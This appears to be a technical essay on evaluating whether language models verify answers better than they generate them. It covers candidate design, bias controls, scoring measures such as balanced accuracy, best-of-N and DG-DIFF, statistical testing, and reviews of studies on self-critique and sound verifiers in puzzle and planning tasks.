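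The claim is about how models compare with people. A model can be worse than people at choosing and still choose better than it generates. The human baseline also combined crowd workers' scores on the selection test with a generation score based on judgments of the datasets' reference answers, which other people had written. In the interrogative test, West and colleagues assumed that people could answer questions about their own writing. With images, one system (Midjourney) drew the pictures and others (such as CLIP) chose between them, so those scores don't measure a single model's understanding.

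One exception was writing under precise constraints, such as putting certain words at certain positions in a sentence. GPT-4 was often better at judging whether it had met these constraints than at meeting them.

Later results are mixed. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time, but when asked to produce an example of a concept they had just defined, the models failed 40% of the time. When asked whether a given example fitted the concept, they were wrong about 27% of the time, or 55% on a scale where guessing counts as complete failure. Recognising an example was therefore easier than producing one by the raw error rate, but harder after correcting for guessing. In one case that looks more like a failure of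 generation than of verification, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote a verse that did not rhyme, and then recognised that it did not rhyme.

*GuessBench* (2025) reported a clearer advantage for generation. Gemini 2.0 Flash produced an acceptable picture of a Minecraft build 80% of the time but identified only 40% of the builds it was shown. However, the two tasks had different standards. Many pictures of an object would pass, while the model had to name the builds itself, which is also a kind of generation. Davidson and colleagues found the opposite pattern in much newer models, which could often verify facts they could not produce. These results suggest that neither ability always comes first and that the result depends a good deal on the test.

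### How hard the wrong candidates are

West and colleagues also varied the difficulty of the wrong candidates. For XSUM, a summarisation dataset, the easy candidates were correct summaries of other documents. For harder ones, they replaced up to two names in the correct summary. For the hardest, they swapped names within the source document and had GPT-4 summarise the altered version. GPT-4 chose the right summary 100% of the time against the easy candidates and 19% against the hardest.

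A score of 19% is suspiciously low, since guessing among five options would give 20%. GPT-4 had written the hardest candidates, while a person had written the correct summary, so the low score may reflect a bias toward its own style. The image experiment is more convincing on this point because Midjourney had drawn both the right and the wrong pictures. The accuracy of the OpenCLIP model in that experiment fell from 100% to about 69%, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

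*When Verification Fails* (Liu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) explains why ordinary wrong candidates can be too easy. Benchmark designers often make a false claim by changing one prominent detail. Suppose that, according to a trial report, 12% of patients over 65 had nausea and the rate was higher among younger patients. An ordinary false claim might give the older group's rate as 21%, which a model can reject by checking one number. A harder false claim would apply the 12% to everyone in the trial. That number is in the report, so the model has to combine two statements to see that the claim is wrong.

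That example is invented, but Liu and colleagues built their claims on the same principle. They took a true claim and had GPT-5-mini list five facts from the evidence, three relationships between those facts and three broader conclusions. GPT-5-mini then corrupted one relationship or conclusion, leaving the facts intact, and wrote a false claim based on the result. They did this for clinical trial reports, tables and charts. One researcher checked every claim and discarded between 13% and 16%, mostly because they were ambiguous. That researcher had seen which part was supposed to be wrong, so an independent second opinion would have been better.

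All eight commercial models rejected fewer of these harder false claims than of the ordinary ones, in all three domains. On clinical trials, GPT-5.4's rejection rate fell from 94.1% to 88.7%. Larger model size did not remove the problem. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rejected 93.6% of the ordinary false claims from NLI4CT, a clinical trial benchmark, but only 73.4% of the harder ones.

Testing with only ordinary false claims can greatly inflate a model's headline score. Gemini 3.0 Flash accepted 75.6% of true claims about charts and rejected 87.3% of ordinary false ones, for a balanced accuracy of 81%. It rejected only 60.6% of the harder false claims, which would lower its balanced accuracy to 68%.

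Liu and colleagues then gave the models a list of the relevant facts, which did not consistently help. Explaining how the facts fit together did help. The models seem to have found the facts but failed to combine them, which fits the idea that they check only the most obvious part of a claim.

But part of the drop may come from a general tendency to accept complex claims, since the models also accepted complex true claims more often than ordinary true ones. An evaluator who adds hard wrong candidates should therefore add correct ones of similar complexity, and report results for easy and hard candidates separately.

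### How long the model may reason

A model that can reason at length before its verdict may solve the problem from scratch and compare its answer with the one it was given. The verification test then partly measures generation. If the model can't reason first, it may not have enough space to work through the check. Neither condition suits every purpose, so running both is worthwhile if the budget allows.

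Kong and colleagues gave their models the same maximum output, 128,000 tokens, for writing proofs and for checking them. The reasoning effort has to match too, or the difference between generation and verification can be misleading. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from high to the highest setting increased its score for writing undergraduate proofs from 53.3% to 64.5%, but hardly changed its acceptance and rejection rates when checking proofs. At both settings, it accepted 78% to 79% of valid proofs and rejected 73% to 74% of invalid ones.

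Even with equal token limits, a model may write 60,000 tokens for a proof and 3,000 for a verdict, so the evaluator should record how many tokens the model used on each test and how many replies reached the limit.

Repeated attempts count as extra computation too. The verifier that Kong and colleagues used to mark generated proofs checked each one eight times and accepted it only if every check found it valid. This raised the share of invalid proofs it rejected from 77.0% to 85.0% and lowered the share of valid proofs it accepted by two percentage points. Comparing a verifier that has eight attempts with a generator that has one would be unfair.

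The temperature should match as well. Liu and colleagues found that on tables at temperature 0, the smallest Qwen3 model rejected 86.5% of ordinary false claims but 27% of the harder ones. At temperature 1 the difference disappeared, probably because the extra randomness produced some correct rejections by luck.

### Checking for bias

Even with well-chosen candidates, a model can get verdicts right or wrong for reasons unrelated to their correctness.

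Some models tend to accept what they are given. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of valid proofs, but it also accepted 62% of invalid ones. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) gives a simpler example. When a model was asked for a total in dollars and the problem gave no prices, it replied that it could not tell. When the question included an invented price of $3 each, the model used it without comment. A person might do the same, taking the price as a supposition, but some models attributed invented figures to the passage they had been given.

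Reporting both error rates exposes this tendency, and the evaluator can also repeat the test with a stricter prompt. When Liu and colleagues told Gemini 3.0 Flash to accept a claim only if the evidence supported every part of it, it rejected more of the hard false claims but also more of the true ones. The prompt made the model stricter but no better at telling true claims from false ones. Some models are too strict even without such a prompt. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, and in 94 of them it treated something trivial, such as a conventional omission, as a serious error.

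**Order effects.** A model may favour the first or last candidate regardless of its content. With two candidates, the evaluator can show each pair twice, swapping the order, and count a success only if the model chooses correctly both times. A model that always picks the first candidate then scores zero, and random guessing scores 25%. With more candidates, the correct one should appear equally often in every position. For yes-or-no questions, judging each candidate in a new conversation keeps earlier verdicts from affecting later ones.

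**Style cues.** Crowd workers in the study by West and colleagues often preferred GPT-4's answers to human ones because they were longer or more elegantly written. A model may do the same, and correct answers from a textbook usually differ in style from wrong ones written by a model. Liu and colleagues worried that their harder claims were longer than the ordinary ones, so they rewrote 50 ordinary false claims per domain in longer, more formal language. The models rejected them about as often as before, so length alone does not explain the drop on the harder claims. Another check is to hide the question and the evidence and show only the candidates. If the model still picks the correct ones more often than chance, either the wording reveals which are correct or the model has seen them before.

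**Preference for one's own text.** The simplest precaution is to keep the model that wrote the wrong candidates out of the test, as Ospanov and colleagues did with Claude Opus 4.6. Otherwise, a different model can rewrite the candidates without changing their meaning. Liu and colleagues had Gemini 3.0 Flash rewrite 50 of GPT-5-mini's false claims in each domain and tested GPT-5-mini on both versions. Because every claim was false, a preference for its own wording should have made GPT-5-mini accept more of them and so be less accurate, although Liu and colleagues expected the opposite. The results showed no consistent pattern. GPT-5-mini was equally accurate on both versions for clinical trials, more accurate on its own wording for tables (82% against 74%) and less accurate on it for charts (66% against 78%). With 50 claims per domain, these are differences of four and six claims.

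**A correct answer can come from wrong reasoning.** Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, by an invalid method. If the evaluator labels candidates by their final answers, a verifier that objects to the method will be marked wrong for a valid objection. The evaluator should therefore state in the prompt whether the model is judging the answer or the argument, and label the candidates by the same rule. If the argument matters, an expert has to read it. The evaluator can then include some candidates with a correct answer and a bad argument, and ask about the answer and the argument separately.

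## Scoring verification and generation on one scale

Subtracting a model's generation accuracy from its verification accuracy is a misleading way to compare the two, because the difference depends on how many of the answers are wrong. Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly and gives the right verdict on 78% of its own answers, a difference of 38 points. A verifier that rejected every answer without reading it would be right 60% of the time, which is 20 points above the generation accuracy. If only 10% of the answers were correct, the same verifier would score 80 points above it.

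A verifier can score well by accepting every answer when most answers are right. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) gives the example of a rater who scores 90% by accepting every answer from a model that is correct 90% of the time. Davidson and colleagues use the same kind of subtraction to define one version of their gap, for a model that checks a single answer of its own, but their experiments report balanced accuracy.

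Several better measures are available for different purposes. We can compare them using a generator with an accuracy of *p* = 0.40 and a verifier that accepts a share *T* = 0.90 of correct answers and a share *F* = 0.30 of wrong ones. This verifier is right 78% of the time, because 0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.78. We assume for now that all the questions are equally hard and that the samples are independent.

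### Correcting for guessing

Balanced accuracy is (*T* + 1 − *F*)/2, or (0.90 + 0.70)/2 = 0.80 in the example. It measures how well a verifier separates right answers from wrong ones when both kinds of error matter equally, and it does not depend on how many of the candidates are right or wrong.

Balanced accuracy still isn't comparable with generation accuracy, because guessing scores 0.50 on verification and close to zero on generation. The usual correction is (score − chance)/(1 − chance), where chance is the expected score from guessing. On a test with four options, for example, a score of 55% becomes (0.55 − 0.25)/0.75, or 40%. For balanced accuracy, the formula simplifies to *T* − *F*, which is 0.60 here. *VerifierBench* (2026), which tests programs that models write to check the work of AI agents, uses *T* − *F* multiplied by 100. It also counts a crash or a missing verdict as a failure,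 so a verifier cannot raise its score by giving no verdict on hard cases.

In the tests by Davidson and colleagues, GPT 5.4 at low reasoning effort had a balanced accuracy of 73% on verification and a score of 45% on generation. The correction for chance lowers the verification score to 46%, which reduces the difference from 28 points to one. The two scores now have the same floor and ceiling, but they still measure success at different tasks, so similar scores don't mean that the model is equally good at both.

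Davidson and colleagues also give a correction for the more common class, which suits an evaluator who knows what mix of candidates the verifier will face. It takes the verifier's accuracy on that mix and subtracts the accuracy of always accepting or always rejecting, whichever is higher. In the example, always rejecting is right 60% of the time, so the corrected score is 0.78 − 0.60 = 0.18. A verifier with a negative score can still be useful. If 90% of the candidates were wrong, a verifier with the same error rates would be right 72% of the time and score 0.72 − 0.90 = −0.18, but keeping only the answers it accepts would raise the share of correct ones from 10% to 25%.

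Verifiers with the same balanced accuracy can make different mistakes. One that accepts every correct answer and 40% of wrong ones scores 0.80, the same as the verifier in the example. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark for checking mathematical solutions step by step, therefore adds the harmonic mean of *T* and 1 − *F*, which is low if either is low. This mean is 0.79 for the verifier in the example, 0.75 for the more lenient one and zero for one that rejects everything. Reporting *T* and *F* directly is simpler and lets readers calculate whichever summary they prefer.

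### Letting the verifier choose

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* puts verification and generation on the same scale by using the verifier to select answers. In this method, called best-of-N selection, the generator writes N answers to a question, the verifier picks the one it rates highest, and the evaluator marks that answer as usual. The verifier's score is then an accuracy on the same questions as the generator's, so one can be meaningfully subtracted from the other.

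If the generator in the example produces two answers, both are correct 16% of the time and both are wrong 36% of the time, so the choice matters only in the remaining 48%. In those mixed pairs, the verifier accepts the correct answer and rejects the wrong one with probability 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.63. It gives both the same verdict with probability 0.34, and a coin toss then picks the correct answer half the time. This method therefore picks the correct answer in 0.63 + 0.17 = 80% of mixed pairs. Best-of-2 accuracy is 0.16 + 0.48 × 0.80 = 0.544, a gain of 0.144 over the generator alone.

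Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) give the general formula for two answers in *ROC-n-reroll*, *p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*)*A*. Here *A* is the probability that the verifier scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, with ties counted as half. This is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For yes-or-no verdicts it equals balanced accuracy, so it is again 0.80 in the example. A perfect verifier would raise accuracy by *p*(1 − *p*) = 0.24. The verifier in the example achieves 60% of that gain, which matches its balanced accuracy corrected for guessing, 0.60.

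The paper on self-critiquing gives two reasons for preferring best-of-N to accuracy. First, the verifier does not have to be calibrated to the share of correct answers, which differs between generators. Second, best-of-N compares answers to the same question, so recognizing that a question is hard does not raise a verifier's score. For texts such as summaries, which are rarely just right or wrong, the paper also uses a win rate, the probability that people prefer the chosen text to a fresh one from the generator. When answers are simply right or wrong, the win rate is (1 + gain)/2, which is 0.572 in the example. A win rate of 0.5 means no gain.

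Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, use nearly the same measure under the name DG-DIFF, for discrimination minus generation. The model writes several answers, and its generation score is the score of one chosen at random. The model then sees all the answers together and picks one as the best, and the score of that answer is its discrimination score. Both scores have the same possible range because they come from the same candidates. If the model doesn't make a valid choice, it gets the score of the worst candidate, which is more lenient than a zero when every candidate is good.

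In the example, DG-DIFF is again 0.144 if the model chooses between the two answers according to its separate verdicts on them. It may choose better or worse when it sees both answers side by side.

A DG-DIFF of zero means that the model's choices are no better than picking at random, though it is easy to misread as equal skill at both tasks. It can also mean that the model had nothing to choose between, because its answers to each question were all right or all wrong. The evaluator should therefore report how many questions had both right and wrong candidates.

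### Two gaps with the same name

A verifier can also discard answers instead of choosing among them. *Mind the Gap* defines the generation-verification gap as the accuracy of the remaining answers minus the accuracy of the original set. In the example, the verifier accepts correct answers that make up 36% of the original set (0.40 × 0.90) and wrong answers that make up 18% (0.60 × 0.30). Accuracy after filtering is *pT*/(*pT* + (1 − *p*)*F*) = 0.36/0.54 = 0.667, so the gap is 0.667 − 0.40 = 0.267.

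If the verifier gives scores, the evaluator has to set a threshold, either a fixed score or a fixed share of the answers to each question. A stricter threshold often raises the gap but keeps fewer answers, so the evaluator should also report the share kept. Here it is 54%, so a system needs 1.85 samples on average to get one accepted answer.

Whether 0.667 is good enough depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, count a correct answer as 1, a wrong one as a loss and no answer as 0. On this scale, releasing the accepted answers in the example does more harm than good if the loss from a wrong answer is more than twice the gain from a correct one.

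An absolute gap is hard to interpret when the generator is good. At 99% accuracy, the gap can't exceed one percentage point even if the verifier is perfect. *Mind the Gap* therefore also defines a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each question by the largest improvement possible and averages the results. In the example it is 0.267/0.60 = 0.444. The relative gap still depends somewhat on the generator's accuracy. With the same verifier error rates, it would be 0.167 at 10% generator accuracy and 0.664 at 99%. In practice the error rates would change too, since the few mistakes of a very good generator are likely to be subtle.

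*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same name for a different quantity, pass@K minus the accuracy of the answer the verifier selects. This measures how often the generator produced a correct answer that the system then failed to pick, so "selection shortfall" is a clearer name. In the example, pass@2 is 1 − 0.60² = 0.64, and the shortfall is 0.64 − 0.544 = 0.096.

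A better verifier raises the gap in *Mind the Gap* but lowers the gap that Saad-Falcon and colleagues use. The table compares the verifier in the example with one that accepts only 10% of wrong answers and one that rejects every answer.

| Measure | Verifier in the example | Accepts only 10% of wrong answers | Rejects everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of verdicts minus generation accuracy | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
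| Balanced accuracy | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy corrected for the commoner class | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Best-of-2 gain (also DG-DIFF) | 0.144 | 0.192 | 0 |
| Generation-verification gap (filtering) | 0.267 | 0.457 | undefined |
| Relative gap | 0.444 | 0.762 | undefined |
| Selection shortfall (K = 2) | 0.096 | 0.048 | 0.24 |

The shortfall also depends heavily on the number of samples. With one sample it is zero for any verifier, because there is nothing to choose. For the verifier in the example it is 0.096 with two samples, 0.268 with five and 0.328 with ten. It grows even though the verifier is no worse, because Pass@K rises to 0.994 with ten samples while the accuracy of the selected answer levels off near 0.667, the accuracy after filtering. Stroebl and colleagues stress that more samples cannot raise accuracy above this limit, because they do not make the verifier less likely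 to accept a wrong answer.

Luck can also inflate Pass@K. A generator that guesses at random on a four-option question will pick the right option at least once in ten tries about 94% of the time. A large shortfall on a multiple-choice test may therefore come mostly from lucky guesses that no verifier could fairly be expected to recognise.

The evaluator should test with the number of samples that the system will use, because a result for two or three samples is a poor guide to performance with fifty. Dorner and colleagues prove that best-of-N accuracy at small N does not determine accuracy at large N, since with many samples the outcome depends on the few answers that the verifier scores highest. On one school mathematics problem, several verifiers gave almost the same accuracy up to three samples and then diverged.

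### When some questions are harder than others

The example treats every question as equally hard, but real questions vary in difficulty. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average success rate of 27% on 128 problems from the MATH benchmark. If all the problems were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them at least once in ten tries. The success rates measured for individual problems gave only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of them. The evaluator should therefore calculate pass@K for each question and then average the results. If *c* of *n* samples for a question are correct, an unbiased estimate is 1 − C(*n* − *c*, K)/C(*n*, K), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to pick *b* items from *a*.

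Differences in difficulty between questions can also inflate a verifier's score. Suppose half the questions are easy, with 90% of answers correct, and half are hard, with 10% correct. A verifier that accepts every answer to an easy question and rejects every answer to a hard one would accept 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.90. Its best-of-N gain would still be zero, because it cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one on any question.

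If the evaluator pooled all the answers before filtering, this verifier would seem to raise accuracy from 50% to 90%, even though it had only discarded the hard questions. Filtering within each question, as the definition in *Mind the Gap* requires, reveals this. It also leaves some questions with no accepted answers, so the evaluator needs a rule for scoring them. Counting them as failures is reasonable if the system has to answer every question.

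Real verifiers benefit somewhat from this effect. For one verifier on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, Iyengar found an AUROC of 0.79 when comparing answers across all tasks but 0.75 when comparing answers within the same task. The difference is modest, so most of this verifier's skill did not come from recognising easy tasks. Reporting both figures shows how much of a verifier's score does.

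### How sure to be of a difference

A gain of 14 points may be luck if the test is small. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting a standard error with every score. For an accuracy *s* on *n* independent questions, the standard error is √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*), and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of *s*.

Verification and generation scores usually come from the same questions, so the evaluator should compare them question by question. A hard question tends to lower both scores, and pairing them removes this shared variation. In the best-of-2 example with 200 questions, the gain is 14.4 points, with a margin of error of 9.7 points if the scores are treated as unrelated and 6.5 if they are paired. Using the average of the two candidates as the generation score, instead of picking one at random, would reduce the margin further to 4.4.

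Jiang and colleagues used McNemar's test, a paired test for results that are either right or wrong. It ignores questions on which the random answer and the chosen one were both right or both wrong. Of the 200 questions in the example, we would expect about 38 where only the chosen answer was right and 10 where only the random one was. If choosing made no difference, those 48 questions should split about evenly, and a split this favourable to choosing would occur less than once in ten thousand tests. For answers marked on a scale, they used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which accounts for the size of each difference.

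A verification test with 200 questions and ten candidates each yields 2,000 verdicts, but they are not independent, because a model that misunderstands a question may misjudge all ten candidates. Standard errors therefore have to be clustered by question, which means treating each question's results as a group. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that clustering by passage tripled the standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

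A simple remedy is the cluster bootstrap, which the software library *evalci* (2026) provides. The program draws whole questions at random, with replacement, until it has as many as the original test, then recalculates the score. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. The method also works for measures with no simple formula for the standard error, such as the relative gap.

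Sampling several answers to each question reduces the error from the model's own randomness, but not the error from which questions the test happens to include. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, two samples per question cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, four cut it by half, and no number can cut it by more than two thirds. Doubling the number of questions halves the variance, and adding more keeps reducing it. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier scores, since that changes the model's behaviour and can make the scores less precise.

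An evaluator who tests enough models will find a significant result by chance. Jiang and colleagues ran 56 tests and found two significant at the 5% level. If choosing made no difference in any of them, chance alone would produce about three. *evalci* can apply Holm's correction. For 56 tests, this compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/56, the next smallest with 0.05/55, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

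Jiang and colleagues' null hypothesis was that models are no better at choosing among their answers than at generating them. Failing to reject this hypothesis does not show that it is true. In the example, the verifier really does add 14 points, but with only 25 questions the expected split would be about five to one, which is not significant (p = 0.11). A two-sided test at the 5% level would need about 80 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting that gain, and about 750 to have the same chance of detecting a gain of five points.

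The evaluator needs an equivalence test to claim that two scores are practically equal. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses such tests, with bounds fixed in advance. The evaluator might decide, for instance, that a difference under three points is too small to matter. The scores count as equivalent at the 5% level only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −3 and +3 points. Showing this for best-of-2 with the generator in the example takes at least 720 questions, even if the measured difference is zero.

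## Testing whether a model can judge its own answers

A model's own mistakes may be unusually hard for it to catch, because the misunderstanding that led to a wrong answer may also lead the model to approve it. A good score on verifying answers from people or other models therefore doesn't show that a model can check its own work.

To test this directly, the evaluator samples several answers to each question from the model and marks them. The same model then picks one answer per question in a new conversation, without seeing the marks. The evaluator repeats the selection on the same answers with a different model as the judge, and again with a sound verifier, a program that accepts an answer only if it is correct. It also helps to record the accuracy of a random pick and of the most common answer. Suppose ten answers to each question give these results.

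| Who or what picks the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random pick | 40% |
| Most common answer | 47% |
| The same model | 49% |
| A different model | 60% |
| Sound verifier | 78% |

In this invented case, the model beats random picks by 9 points, so its judgements carry some information. But taking the most common answer gains 7 points without any judging. A model that sees all ten answers together may only be counting how often each one appears, so the evaluator should have it judge each answer separately.

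The second model gains another 11 points, so the first model missed correct answers that another judge could recognise. But the second model may just be better at the subject. To check, the evaluator can have each model judge both models' answers. Suppose their balanced accuracy averages 64% on their own answers and 75% on each other's. Both models and both sets of answers count equally in each average, so the difference comes from models judging their own answers, rather than from a better judge or an easier set.

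The sound verifier never accepts a wrong answer, but it might reject a correct one. If it also accepts every correct answer, it makes no errors of judgement, and its 78% equals pass@10. In that case, the model never produced a correct answer to the other 22% of questions, so no judge could have helped.

Many systems have the model criticise its answer and try again. This mixes judging with revising, so the evaluator needs a control in which the model makes the same number of fresh attempts without feedback. The questions should also have many possible answers, because with only four options, a model can reach the right one after three rejections just by not repeating itself.

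When a test has a model check and revise its answer in a loop, nobody who knows the correct answer should decide when the loop stops. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) compares loops that include a person to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from its questioner. If a person keeps prompting until the answer is right, the model is only guessing while the person judges which guess is correct.

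### Early tests of choosing and criticising

In 2022, OpenAI's *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* compared two ways for a model to choose between two of its own answers. The researchers trained each model to write summaries, to say whether a summary had flaws, and to write critiques. In one example, a summary placed a story about "Minecraft Steve" in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the summary should have mentioned the video game.

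The first way used the model's verdict on whether each answer had flaws. The second used its written critiques, and people judged whether each critique was valid and how serious the flaw was. Both improved on a single answer, except on tasks the model could not do at all.

Selecting answers by verdict worked better than selecting them by critique for summaries and 3SAT logic problems. Selecting by critique worked better for six-digit addition and for RACE, a reading comprehension test. A program checked the critiques for every task except summaries. As the models got larger, the advantage of verdicts on summaries stayed about the same.

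The paper suggests that models detect flaws that they do not put into words. If anything, the comparison was biased against this conclusion, because people discarded invalid critiques, so a model could gain by guessing at flaws. But a verdict can also rest on clues that would make no sense as a critique. For instance, a model might recognise a writer's style and have learned that this writer's summaries tend to be bad. The human marks were also unreliable. People found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they had a model's critiques, so they must have missed many on their own.

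Jiang and colleagues used models without this special training and found much less. They asked 14 models, up to GPT-4-turbo, to choose among four of their own answers to questions in school mathematics (GSM8K), general knowledge (TriviaQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and open-ended instructions (MT-Bench). In 54 of 56 tests, they found no significant advantage over picking at random. (They did not run GPT-4-turbo on MT-Bench, so their table actually contains 55 results.)

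The sampling method limited how much the model could gain by choosing among its own answers. The researchers sampled four answers per question at a temperature of 0.7, which they considered low enough to keep all the answers highly probable. If the four answers agree, it doesn't matter which one the model picks. GPT-4-turbo already got 93.6% of GSM8K questions right, so even a perfect judge could have added at most 6.4 points, and less if all four answers to some questions were wrong. The model's own choices added 0.7 points. Reporting pass@4, the share of questions with at least one correct answer among the four, next to each result would show how much a perfect judge could have gained.

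The null hypothesis was that choosing is no better than generating, so non-significant results do not prove that choosing has no advantage. Together, the results suggest a small advantage for stronger models. Across all the models, 28 of the 55 differences favoured choosing and 25 favoured generating. For GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo and the two 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-3 models, 14 of 15 favoured choosing. If each difference were equally likely to go either way, at least 14 of the 15 would favour choosing about once in 2,000 times. This somewhat overstates the evidence, because the models answered the same questions, but the pattern is still hard to dismiss.

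Some of the published p-values also look too large. The paper reports p = 0.07 for LLaMA-2 13B's gain of 1.4 points on TriviaQA, which is about 250 of the 17,944 questions. The paper used McNemar's test, which cannot give a one-sided p-value above 0.04 for a net gain of that size, whatever the results on individual questions. Perhaps the tests used fewer questions than the paper lists.

The worst result in the table is partly due to the answer format. LLaMA-2 7B scored 37.1% on TriviaQA when one of its answers was picked at random, but 20.2% when it chose the answer itself. However, 25.8% of its replies did not name a valid option, and each of those received the score of the worst candidate. When Jiang and colleagues had the model repeat its chosen answer in full, its score rose to 29.3%, even though slightly more replies were invalid. Because the answer format can affect the score separately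 from the ability being tested, evaluators should report the share of invalid choices separately.

For TriviaQA, Jiang and colleagues also made the wrong candidates easier to reject by replacing the model's wrong answers with correct answers to other questions. The models then did much better at choosing answers than at generating them. They could evidently follow the instructions and reject irrelevant answers, but they failed to reject their own plausible mistakes.

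A model's pre-training task may also matter. Two Flan models, whose pre-training included filling gaps in text, gained 4 to 6 points from choosing on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. But their training data also differed from that of the other models, so the cause is uncertain.

### Larger models and the disagreement about facts

In *Mind the Gap*, researchers sampled 128 answers to each question, had the model judge each one, and measured how much accuracy rose when they kept only the answers it approved. They used base models, which are trained only to predict text, so that differences in later training would not affect the comparison.

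On school and competition mathematics, nearly every method of judging failed to improve the smallest models' results, even though some of their answers were correct. With some methods, such as reasoning step by step and then giving a score out of ten, the relative gap (the improvement divided by the largest improvement possible) grew steadily with the computation used in pre-training. The absolute gap showed no such trend.

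A larger model judges answers better but also makes subtler mistakes. The researchers separated these two effects by pairing different generators and judges. The gap grew with the size of the judge and shrank with the size of the generator when the other was held fixed. If the gap stays the same in a larger model, that model may therefore be a much better judge of answers that are much harder to judge.

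Sudoku gave a less expected result. The researchers used 4×4 puzzles, where checking a grid seems far easier than filling it in.

| Qwen-2 model | Accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.66% | −0.09 |
| 1.5B | 0.62% | 0.04 |
| 7B | 2.09% | −0.07 |
| 72B | 8.82% | 16.99 |

Filtering nearly tripled the accuracy of the largest model, to about 26%, but did not help the others. The 7-billion-parameter model produced about 770 correct grids among nearly 37,000 answers, but its judgements did not distinguish them from the incorrect ones. The researchers suggest that most models' training data includes examples of people checking mathematics but very few of anyone checking a Sudoku. The limit of 512 tokens per check may also have been tight for a model that goes through four rows, four columns and four boxes in writing. An evaluator who repeats the test should raise this limit.

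*Mind the Gap* also tested general knowledge with Natural Questions, where the Qwen-2 models gained less than one point at every size. The researchers concluded that a model needs the same knowledge to check a fact as to state it. Davidson and colleagues, by contrast, found that models could often verify facts they could not produce.

The two results are compatible because the models judged different answers. Davidson and colleagues supplied the correct answer and asked whether it was right. *Mind the Gap* showed the models only their own answers. Suppose a model would recognise the year of a treaty but never writes it in 128 attempts. It can pass the first test, but in the second it has no correct answer to select, so filtering doesn't help, however good its memory is.

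Exposure in training may also matter. Davidson and colleagues found that the gap opens at intermediate levels of exposure and closes with more, so it would be missing if the models had learned most of the facts in Natural Questions well. But the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model answered only 29% of the questions correctly, and the 72-billion-parameter model only 41%. Exposure alone can explain the missing gap only if the models knew some facts very well, hardly knew the others, and knew few moderately well.

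To settle this, an evaluator could take the questions that a model answered wrongly every time and show the model the correct answers mixed with its own wrong ones. If it accepts the correct answers more often than the wrong ones, it had knowledge that a test on its own answers could not reveal. If it does no better than chance, its training data probably contained too little about those facts for it to recognise them.

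*Mind the Gap* also trained models on the answers they had approved, and repeated the process. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. Single-answer accuracy rose, but pass@K at large K fell, perhaps because the models had been rejecting correct answers they rarely produced. A small gap can therefore mean that training has already gained all it can from the model's judgement.

### Replacing the model's judgement with a program

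Puzzles and planning problems allow a cleaner comparison because a program can judge every answer correctly. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning Tasks*, tested GPT-4 on four kinds of problem, with 100 of each. In Game of 24, the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, the solver colours the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour. Blocksworld requires a plan for rearranging stacks of blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same problem with the names of objects and actions disguised.

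Stechly and colleagues had GPT-4 propose an answer and judge it in a separate query. If GPT-4 rejected the answer, it tried again with access to all its earlier attempts and critiques, for up to 15 rounds. The researchers then replaced GPT-4 as the judge with a sound verifier program. In some runs the program reported only that an answer was wrong, and in others it identified the first error. Finally, they removed the feedback and repeated the same question until the verifier accepted an answer or the attempts ran out.

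| Condition | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 5% | 16% | 40% | 4% |
| Most common of 15 answers | 6% | 14% | 42% | 4% |
| GPT-4 judges itself | 3% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| Sound verifier says only "wrong" | 36% | 38% | 60% | 10% |
| Sound verifier names first error | 38% | 37% | 87% | 8% |
| Sound verifier, up to 15 fresh answers | 28% | 40% | 68% | 9% |
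| Sound verifier, up to 25 fresh answers | 42% | 44% | 72% | 14% |

Self-critique lowered the score on three of the four tasks. The drops in Game of 24 and Mystery Blocksworld were two and four problems, which could easily be chance. The drop in graph colouring is too large for that, and clearly happened because GPT-4 rejects correct answers. In a separate count of its verdicts, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings. A loop that relies on these verdicts discards a correct first answer and continues until it runs out of rounds, usually ending with a worse answer.

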